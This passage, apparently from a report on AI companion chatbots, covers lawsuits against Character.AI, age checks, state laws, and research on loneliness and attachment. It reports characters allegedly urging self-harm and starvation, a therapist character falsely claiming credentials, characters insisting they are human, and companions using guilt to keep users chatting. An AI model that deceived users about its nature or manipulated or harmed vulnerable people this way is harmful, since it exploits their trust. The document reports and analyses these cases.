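The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticises nearly all of this. He thinks a model's words are obviously speech, and that the real question is whose speech they are. He also rejects the line between an app's design and its content, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the characters say. This second objection is strong for a filter, which screens words, but weaker for a reporting button, which a company can add without changing the characters' replies.

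Goldman also argued that the First Amendment rules out compulsory age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened this argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. That decision concerned sexual material and left open what a state may require of a storytelling app.

In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with similar suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked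 to teen suicide* (2026). The May 2025 ruling can still influence other judges, but it doesn't bind them.

### Kentucky's allegations

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. The suit also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and was still undecided in October 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters to hold children's attention at the expense of their well-being, and that the founders knew about the risks from their earlier work at Google. The complaint covers characters made by both the company and its users.

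In October 2026 Kentucky released passages that the original complaint had blacked out. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several chats from 2025. In one, a character allegedly responded to a user who felt bad about their appearance by insulting them and recommending starvation. In another, a character allegedly encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The state says that at least some of the users were children. It isn't clear how these chats came about, and a court would need to see the characters' definitions and the earlier messages to judge who was responsible for the replies.

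Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour and couldn't. The company had added safeguards by then, which may be why. But one reporter's trial is weak evidence, particularly if harmful replies tend to appear late in a conversation.

### Who is liable when a user wrote the character

Suppose Nora tells a customer to stop taking his antidepressants. If her card doesn't mention medicine, her author has done little wrong, because the company chose the model, wrote the hidden instructions and decided which replies to block. If the author wrote in the card that Nora should talk people out of taking medication, the author shares the blame, but the company's software still generated and delivered the reply.

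In the United States, the answer depends partly on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for information that comes from someone else. Anyone who helped to create the information "in whole or in part" counts as a source. The company therefore has a good claim to protection for Nora's greeting, which her author wrote, but a much weaker one for her replies, which the company's model generates. *Garcia* left this question open.

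Product liability makes a character's author less important. No author can add an age check to Character.AI or give users a way to report a character, so a claim that these features are missing is a claim against the company. This approach is attractive to families because many authors are anonymous, few could pay damages, and some are children.

The supplier of the model may be liable too. The claims against Google relied on its close ties with Character.AI, including shared technology and cloud services. A Google spokesman told Reuters that Google had played no part in developing Character.AI's products. Goldman fears that the component theory could make any model supplier liable for apps it doesn't control, which would discourage suppliers from letting others build on their models. A court could limit the theory to suppliers that helped adapt the model for the app.

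Garcia also argued for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it was careful. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, objects that courts see the harm an AI system does but not its less visible benefits, so they could discourage systems that do more good than harm. His objection is more convincing when the harm comes from a model's unpredictable replies than when it comes from the lack of an age check, because a company can add one and keep most of the product's benefits.

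### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Their daily chat limit started at two hours and fell as the date approached, according to Fortune (2025). They kept their old conversations and could use them to make short audio and video stories.

Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, told Mashable that the decision was a response to unanswered questions about how long-term chatbot use affects teenagers, not to specific safety concerns. The company also cited inquiries from regulators. It had already tried parental reports, stricter filters and a separate model, and lawsuits had continued.

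Outside experts mostly welcomed the ban, with reservations. Nomisha Kurian, an AI safety researcher, told the BBC that it helps to separate creative play from more personal and emotionally sensitive exchanges (*Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). Matt Navarra, a social media expert, saw the ban as an admission that filtering was not enough, but said teenagers might move to less safe services. Lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly some teenagers would lose a companion.

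The replacement, Stories, lets minors choose a scenario for characters to act out. Kentucky alleges that it still includes explicit romance and violence. The ban is voluntary. During the company's bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

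### Age checks and their errors

To ban minors, a platform has to identify them. Asking for a birthdate stops only those who answer honestly, and Kentucky alleges that in January 2026 minors could still reach open-ended chat by giving a false one. Checking an identity document is more accurate, but it excludes adults who have none and creates a record that could leak.

Character.AI estimates users' ages before asking for proof. According to Futurism, its system includes an in-house tool that analyses users' chats and connected accounts. The system also uses signals such as a verified adult account on another service. Users who disagree with the estimate can prove their age to an outside company, for example with a state identity card.

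Age estimates go wrong in both directions. Suppose a platform has 100,000 users under 18 and 900,000 adults, and its system recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It leaves 10,000 minors in open-ended chat and shuts out 45,000 adults, a third of everyone it shuts out. Some adults may also be misclassified more often than others. Judging age from chats could work badly for adults who write high-school romances, which are among the most popular stories on Character.AI.

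Adults who appeal have to give up some privacy. Someone who has told a companion things they have never told anyone else may not want to show an identity card to keep talking to it. Having a separate company do the check helps, as long as it tells the platform only whether the user is over 18 and then deletes the document.

The opposite mistake, treating a child as an adult, can leave the child worse off than before. ParentsTogether warns that children who use Character.AI as adults have very few protections. If a platform has strict rules for children and hardly any for adults, every error has serious consequences. The platform could reduce the harm by keeping some protections for everyone, such as crisis messages and a ban on characters claiming to be therapists. It could also reserve its most explicit characters for adults who have proved their age, and let users it has only estimated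 to be adults use the rest.

### What teenagers were making

Annabel Blake, Eduardo Velloso and Marcus Carter of the University of Sydney think a blanket ban goes too far. *How do teens really use AI companions?* describes a study they published in 2026. Between July 2024 and March 2025, they followed Character.AI's official community on the chat service Discord, which had more than 500,000 members, and analysed 2,236 posts by people aged 13 to 17. Of these users, 59% had created their own characters.

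Blake and colleagues found that teenagers used characters for three broad purposes. Some wanted comfort and turned, for example, to Percy Jackson, the hero of a children's book series, during a painful period or before a maths test. Others explored stories, and one wrote a three-book saga through conversations with characters. A third group used characters to try out identities or rework difficult situations from their own lives. The researchers also sorted the characters into seven types.

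| Type | What the character is |
|---|---|
| Soother | A source of emotional support |
| Narrator | A cast for a longer story |
| Trickster | A partner for jokes and for testing limits |
| Icon | A reworked celebrity or fan character |
| Dark Soul | A troubled, emotionally complex figure |
| Proxy | A version of someone the author knows, such as an annoying sister |
| Mirror | A version of the author |

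They mainly argue that these uses carry different risks, so a single rule for all of them makes little sense, much like treating all screen time alike. They also object to tests with fake accounts that assume in advance what a teenager wants to do. That description fits some conversations in the ParentsTogether test.

The study is good evidence that the ban took something valuable from some teenagers, but much weaker evidence about safety. People who join an official fan community tend to like the product, and a teenager in an intense private relationship with a character may never post about it there. Counting creative uses also can't show how often the same users came to harm. A bad reply could hurt most in some of the types that seem most valuable, such as the Soother and the Proxy.

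The two kinds of evidence would support a policy between unrestricted chat and a complete ban. A platform could let teenagers write characters, build worlds with them and export the text, while limiting session length and leaving out romance, unprompted messages and long-term memory. A Narrator would still work fairly well under these limits, but a Soother would lose much of its appeal. The platform would still need reliable filters, because a teenager can express real distress in any story. A company that can't provide them has a good reason to keep the ban, even though some users would lose a hobby they have learned from.

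### What the law requires

California and New York define companion chatbots differently (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law covers only systems that remember earlier sessions to personalise their replies, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

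A user-written character with no memory between sessions may fall outside New York's law but inside California's. Ayrin's Leo raises another problem because he ran on ChatGPT. New York exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that the state's law doesn't cover ChatGPT, even when a user has written a boyfriend into the settings. California's test depends more on what the system can do.

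California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires a similar procedure and requires companies to remind all users that the companion isn't human.

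Character.AI users average about two hours a day on the platform, so many would never see the reminders, which appear only after three hours of continuous chat. A notice at the start of a chat would reach everyone, including people who are mistaken about what they are talking to.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of several kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared this would amount to a ban on minors using such tools. Blake and colleagues make much the same objection to Character.AI's policy.

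Other state rules concern characters that pose as professionals. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional in August 2025, and California bars AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. A platform can check for such characters fairly easily by searching names and greetings for professional titles, but it then has to decide how to handle professionals in fictional stories, such as a psychiatrist in a murder mystery.

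In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their chatbots affect children and how they limit the risks. Such orders gather information and don't accuse a company of breaking the law or set rules, though the answers can lead to later cases. In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would require age checks and ban AI companions for minors. Congress had not passed it by the end of the year. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but the same order exempts child safety rules from its proposed federal override of state laws.

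The European Union has no law specifically about AI companions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's disclosure duty for chatbots was due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

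China's internet regulator published more detailed draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a special mode for minors, guardians' consent before a minor uses such a service for emotional companionship, and a human who takes over when a user threatens suicide. It also forbids services from stopping users who want to leave. Having a person take over could save lives, but a user who believes they are confiding in a character may suddenly have a stranger reading the conversation.

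### Characters that say they are human

Disclosure rules do not settle what the character itself may say. In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* on asking characters on five services whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller and an Oscar Wilde character both said yes. A Kindroid character claimed to be human, "mostly". A Nomi character said it was definitely human, but when asked again it couldn't say whether it was an AI. Pi, a general chatbot, said that it was an AI.

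On Nastia, one character said it wasn't quite human and another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". These conflicting answers suggest that the model wasn't reliably following any company rule on the question. The answer may have depended on each character's definition, or on random variation in the model's output.

These tests were few and informal, and some replies were more worrying than others. A user who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde knows that he died in 1900, and an answer about language models would spoil the scene. The Nastia character's reply is more worrying, because Phillips had asked it directly at the start of the chat and nothing in its reply suggested it was part of a story. The therapist character in the ParentsTogether test was worse still, because when Emma asked whether it was a real person, it claimed years of training and a university degree.

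A banner above the chat may satisfy a law such as SB 243 even while the character below it claims to be human. An adult enjoying a story can cope with the contradiction, but a lonely 13-year-old may ignore the banner as small print and believe the character because it sounds like a friend.

Platforms could address this without making every character break the scene. When a user asks whether the character is human, the program could display a fixed notice outside the story: "You are talking to an AI. No person is writing these replies." Oscar Wilde could then answer in his own way. For minors, and for any character that offers advice or support, the notice should replace the reply, because those users are the most likely to be asking in earnest. The program will sometimes mistake a line of dialogue for a real question, but an unnecessary notice delays the user only a moment.

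## Effects on loneliness, well-being and dependence

A companion chatbot that passes every filter can still leave someone more or less lonely after a year. To tell which, researchers have to estimate how the same person would have felt without it. Randomised trials do this better than surveys, which do it badly, but the trials so far have been short.

### A survey of Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. (A different team ran the museum robot experiment.) Of these users, 237 also donated chats from a total of 4,664 sessions. The study, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

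Companionship looked rare or very common depending on how the researchers measured it. Only 11.8% of users chose it as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a character. Of the people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. That figure includes some role play, so a romance between two fictional characters could count.

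Across all users, those who used Character.AI more intensely had higher well-being. The intensity scale covered hours, number of characters and emotional connection, so people who liked the product scored higher on it. Users who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used Character.AI equally intensely. This gap is about as large as the one between people with an average number of close friends and relatives and people with clearly fewer.

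The gap was wider among people who used the characters intensely or were more willing to confide in them. The figures below are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Well-being of companionship users compared with others | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
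| By willingness to confide | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

The well-being gap between companionship users and everyone else grew with the amount of chatting because the other users reported higher well-being the more they used the site. Companionship users who chatted a lot were no unhappier than those who chatted a little. But companionship users who confided more did report lower well-being, by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of confiding. Both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose, and neither was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their characters instead.

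People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship and more willing to confide. But the link between companionship and lower well-being was about the same whatever the size of their network. *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, Stanford's own account, reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. But in the regression, intense use went with higher well-being in general, and the link was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 points per standard deviation) than for people with large ones (0.14). Zhang and colleagues describe the same result as friends and relatives making less difference to heavy users' well-being.

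The Stanford article also reports that some users felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. A one-time survey can't measure how people felt before and after.

### How loneliness could produce the same pattern

Suppose characters have no effect on anybody. Of 1,000 users, 300 are lonely people with an average well-being of 3.5, and 700 are not lonely and average 5. Lonely people are more likely to want a companion, so 20% of them choose companionship, compared with 6% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

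- The 102 companionship users include 60 lonely people, and their average well-being is 4.12.
- The other 898 users include 240 lonely people, and their average is 4.60.

The gap is 0.48, the same as in the survey, even though the characters had no effect. A gap can also appear when companionship helps. If it raised each of the 60 lonely people's scores from 3.5 to 3.8, companionship users would still score 0.3 points below the others, and a careless reader would conclude that companions do harm.

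The same reasoning applies to confiding. In the donated chats, 60.8% of conversations with high self-disclosure dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more to confide and score lower on well-being whether or not they talk to a character. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being could lead people to confide. They adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but couldn't adjust for how people felt before they first opened the app.

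### Following users for a year

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured well-being both times, so they could compare people who started out equally happy but used characters to different degrees.

Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The estimate was −0.03 standard deviations and could easily be chance. There was also a small indirect link, because people who used characters heavily at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users at that point had slightly lower well-being. This indirect link was another −0.03, and the equivalent links for companionship and confiding were −0.02 each.

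The researchers then tested whether characters take the place of people. More intense use at the follow-up was associated with less time spent with others in person (−0.17), and more time with others was associated with higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives a very small indirect effect on well-being, about −0.02. The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, in the same questionnaire as use and well-being. Someone who had moved to a new city in the meantime might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more, without the chats causing any of it.

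Another weakness is that almost 63% of the original group didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who did return had started with lower well-being and less intense use than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for this, but it can't fully make up for the missing participants.

The study found that people who used characters intensely at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had initially wanted companionship. A platform that sorts users into storytellers and lonely people when they sign up therefore can't treat those labels as permanent.

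*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people in the study were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time.

### Comparing Replika users with similar people

A quasi-experiment compares a product's users with similar people who didn't take it up. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched these users with three other groups: people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people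 who didn't post about AI. They matched on posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress in the earlier year, which left 1,984 Replika users in the comparison.

The researchers then compared the changes in each group. If the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a matched group, the difference in differences would be 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a hard winter.

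| Extra rise among Replika users, in percentage points | Compared with users of general chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Signs of depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant. In relative terms, the researchers estimate the effect on loneliness at between 63% and 106%, which sounds far worse than the absolute difference, presumably because few posts show loneliness in the first place. Replika users also began to write more about other people, which the researchers count as a good sign.

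This design is better than a survey because it includes the year before, but it has two serious problems. First, it uses someone's first post in a Replika forum to separate "before" from "after", and many people probably used the app for a while before they posted about it. Second, people talk about loneliness in such forums, so joining one could change what they write without changing how they feel.

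The second problem is that a life event may have prompted people to start using a companion. One of the 18 users Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost a partner, and chose a celebrity character as a girlfriend because she had the same positive outlook. A bereavement like this can lead someone both to seek a companion and to express grief in their posts. Matching users on the year before they started can't control for an event that happens just as they start.

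### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

Random assignment deals with both problems, because chance determines who gets the companion. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished the trial.

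The Replika group did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group did after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players who had kept playing.

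The result rules out only a large average effect of a short daily chat. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its participants also hadn't sought out a companion. Someone who turns to Replika after a divorce and talks to it for four hours a night may respond quite differently.

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. After five weeks, attachment had risen by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference was 33 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (2 to 64).

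Percentages exaggerate the change, since moving from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale counts as a 50% rise. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached, though 36 of the 89 active users agreed by the end. One of the five kinds of conversation the researchers suggested was trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some of the attachment was part of the task.

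Dependence, in the sense of losing control over chatbot use, did not rise with attachment over the five weeks. The two groups' changes on a dependence scale differed by less than one percentage point, and both groups gave similar answers on whether AI had reduced their time with friends and family. The active users did give higher ratings to the statements that AI was their main source of emotional support (2.46 against 1.52 out of 5) and that it had worsened their mental health problems (1.57 against 1.22), but most people in both groups disagreed with these statements.

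### Relief that doesn't add up

Some experiments find that companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises several, including some of De Freitas's own. In one set, talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

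The relief came back each day for a week, but it didn't accumulate. This fits the Replika trial's null result, since someone can feel better for an hour every evening and be just as lonely at the end of the month. One of the Character.AI researchers calls companionship from a character a "social snack", which suits such short-lived relief, but the experiments don't show whether this relief stops people from looking for anything more lasting.

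Other comparisons give mixed results. In a six-week trial with college students, a companion designed for wellness improved emotional and general well-being compared with no app, and students felt more connected to their university. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person of similar age. Participants who texted a person had met them briefly face to face, which may have given the human partners an advantage. A fair summary of the trials has to state what the companion was compared with, because a companion can be better than watching videos but worse than texting a new acquaintance.

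In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 (3%) volunteered that it had stopped them from acting on or thinking about suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, and the survey could not include users who had died by suicide. But companions could greatly help a few people even if they do harm on average, which is a reason to be careful about removing them altogether.

### Why the same chatbot affects people differently

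Opposite effects on different people can also average to zero. In the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more on the first day later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships (0.52). They think this pattern explains who feels an effect. Loneliness on the first day did not predict who saw Replika as humanlike.

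Multiplying the two steps gives an indirect effect of 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16, about 57% of the total link between wanting company and reporting an effect. This indirect effect did not appear among people who played word games.

The paper suggests this may be a cause for concern, but the effects people reported were mostly good. By day 21, the correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting a positive effect on one's relationships was 0.71. Scores on an 18-item questionnaire about social health were not significantly related to how humanlike participants found Replika. The simplest explanation is that people who enjoy a chatbot attribute more humanlike qualities to it. Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to see it as humanlike, so this part of the study is as open to doubt as a survey.

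People also carry their expectations from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, the plain study chatbot had no personality beyond an instruction to listen and keep its replies short. Of the 303 Replika and Character.AI users who took the first survey, 110 began weekly chats with it and 84 were still taking part in the fourth week. Their ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the plain chatbot. Some of this may be because certain people rate everything highly, and nobody in the study was new to companions. Still, it is a reason for caution when comparing apps, because Nora's users could be more attached than another character's due to differences between the users themselves.

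### Attachment and caregiving

Researchers disagree about whether these bonds are attachments in the strict sense. Attachment theory describes four signs: closeness, distress at separation, comfort in bad moments (a "safe haven") and enough security to explore the world (a "secure base"). De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four.

- **Closeness:** Some Replika users kept the app open while they worked. In one survey, users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.
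- **Distress at separation:** Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.
- **Safe haven:** The loneliness experiments suggest that people get real, if temporary, comfort.
- **Secure base:** In a survey of 1,060 teenagers, 18% used companions to practise social interaction. De Freitas considers this the weakest part of the evidence.

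De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects. They answer, seem to understand, rarely judge and are always available, a combination that no celebrity, pet or favourite possession offers. The label fits less well when companions are compared with living beings than with other technologies, since family members and pets still ranked above them.

De Freitas's most original claim is that people have a separate motive to look after anyone who seems distressed, and that a companion appeals to this motive when it says it will be lonely. Leaving then feels like abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a comfort. This could also explain how companions displace people, because users would give Leo or Nora the care they might have given a friend. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet could be especially susceptible.

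The experiment on farewells gives this idea only modest support, because a companion that said it needed the user kept people chatting for less time than one that had something more to say. But the participants had only just met the companion, and De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached. An experiment could test this by giving some people weeks with a companion before it makes the appeal.

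### What a stricter review concludes

In a critical review in Addictive Behaviors Reports, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors examined 12 studies of robots, scripted chatbots and newer AI systems (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). They accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but find that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also object to treating an animal-shaped care robot and a chatbot app as one technology.

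Both sides use the same four signs of attachment, so they disagree mainly about how much evidence to require. De Freitas takes each sign from different studies with different users. A stricter reader can accept all of those results and still ask whether any single group of people shows all four signs in a lasting bond. Ayrin comes close but is only one case. A study that followed the same few hundred users for a year and measured all four signs would settle the question.

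The review is limited to work from 2010 to 2025, and its set of studies had to be reconstructed because the records of the original search were lost. Twelve studies can fail to show attachment without showing that it is absent, particularly if most of them never measured it properly.

The criteria for addiction are stricter still. Someone who uses a chatbot for comfort every day is addicted only if they lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or carry on despite real harm.

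Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) think some users meet that description. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes their analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to a chatbot or feared they were. The team compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found three main patterns: absorption in fantasy and role play, emotional attachment, and endless questions and answers. Some people deleted the app and then reinstalled it, and one reported chest pain when not chatting.

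These posts show that some people suffer and feel unable to stop. They can't show how common this is, because the team picked posts that already mentioned addiction. A post also can't establish a diagnosis, and UBC accepts that "AI addiction" isn't one. The senior author, Dongwook Yoon, complains that some researchers deny the problem is real. Impram and Szabo's position is narrower. They doubt that the evidence proves an addiction, which doesn't mean they doubt that someone needs help.

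If a user wants to chat less and can't, the platform has a reason to act, even if psychologists haven't agreed on what to call the problem.

### What customisation contributes

The UBC team lists customisation (including of sexual content), agreeableness and instant replies among the features that contribute to addiction. Customisation is a plausible contributor because a person who can write exactly the lover or fantasy world they want has fewer reasons to close the app. But the team studied posts only from people who felt they had a problem, and did not compare them with equally keen character authors who didn't. Many people who customise heavily may do so because they were already absorbed.

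Hardly any study of well-being separates the effects of customisation from those of the rest of the product. The Character.AI surveys grouped people who write characters with people who chat to characters written by others. The Replika trial compared a whole app with word games, and the five-week study used general assistants. The steering experiments varied warmth and the ChatGPT voice trial varied the voice, but participants didn't write characters in either. The short experiments on authorship varied which participants could customise, but they measured first impressions.

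A direct test of how writing a companion affects people would need three groups over several months. One group would write their own companions, the second would each receive a companion written by someone in the first group, and the third would have no companion. Comparing the first two groups would show what authorship adds, and comparing them with the third would show whether having a companion helps or harms. Until someone runs such a trial, regulators who restrict character editors to protect mental health and companies that advertise them as good for users are both guessing.

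### What a platform could measure

Time spent is a poor measure of well-being. In the Character.AI survey, intense use was associated with higher well-being for most people. A company paid by advertisers also has every reason to count longer use as a success, even when the user loses sleep. Zhang and colleagues argue for asking whether use displaces contact with other people. A platform could invite users to answer a few questions every month about loneliness, sleep, time spent with others in person, and whether they have tried to cut down.

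Platforms can also run experiments that outside researchers can't. When a company introduces a feature such as longer memory, it could give it to a random half of the adults who agree to take part and compare the two groups' answers months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the year-long study, it would have to start with about 4,200 in each. That total of about 8,400 would be a large sample for a university, but it is less than 0.1% of the users of a service with 12 million a month.

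Platforms should keep surveying users after they leave. Ayrin cancelled her subscription while she was making friends, and a survey of current users only would miss people like her, as well as people who left because the companion had made them miserable.

Spotting an individual who is coming to harm is harder, because every sign has an innocent explanation.

| Possible sign | What the platform might see | Innocent explanation |
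|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The user repeatedly deletes the account and comes back, or overrides a time limit they set | They enjoy the app but get bored between stories |
| Other parts of life losing out | Chats move into the hours when the user used to sleep | They work night shifts |
| Distress when access stops | Upset messages follow an outage | They lost a long piece of writing |
| Nobody else to turn to | The user tells the character that they have no one else | The line belongs to a story |
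| Handing over decisions | The user asks the character what to do about medicine, money or a relationship | They also ask a doctor or a friend |

The last two rows draw on *From Reliance to Overreliance*, in which dependence often followed when people confided their problems and received support. Participants came to treat a companion's judgement as reliable. One participant was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Such a remark deserves more attention than long hours of use, because the user lacks other support and is unhappy about it.

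If a user shows several of these signs, or one gets worse over a few weeks, the platform should ask about it without assuming a diagnosis. It could ask whether the user is happy with how much they chat, and offer a daily limit, a pause or details of human support. It can detect the first two signs from chat times and account activity alone. Detecting the others requires software to read the conversation, which many users would rightly resent unless they had agreed to it.

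The offer should also direct users to other activities or people, because a time limit alone doesn't give a lonely person anything else to do or anyone to talk to. In the UBC posts, some people cut down by writing, drawing or playing games instead, but building relationships with other people helped most for those who had become emotionally attached. The platform, rather than Nora, should ask the question, because someone who is attached to her may give the answer they think she wants.

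## Changing or withdrawing a character people are attached to

Some people lose a companion they wanted to keep because the company changes the model, adds a rule or closes the service.

Users have little protection even if they wrote the character themselves. Sam can keep a copy of Nora's card on his own computer, but the company controls the model, the hidden instructions and the filters, so Nora can change or disappear even if her card stays the same. The company usually holds the conversations as well. Character.AI, for example, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

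### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Companions kept their names, faces and histories, but rejected advances they had recently accepted. Many users grieved on Reddit, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

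De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the episode in *Lessons from an app update at Replika AI*. They found that the update made users feel their companion was no longer the same individual, which they call identity discontinuity. This feeling predicted how much users mourned and how strongly they preferred the original to the "new" version. Grief may partly explain the feeling, since someone who is already grieving may be quicker to say that the companion has gone. Still, the finding suggests that the technical size of an update doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt users.

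Soulmate, a smaller companion app, closed at the end of September 2023. Jaime Banks collected users' accounts of the loss for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Some experienced it as the death of someone they loved, while others planned to rebuild the companion in another app. Users who hardly minded were probably less likely to take part.

The case of GPT-4o involved far more people. Many ChatGPT companions ran on this model until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 with little warning. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. In late January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned against the decision under the hashtag #keep4o. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. They probably included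 many of the most attached users, since they had stayed with the old model for six months after GPT-5 came out.

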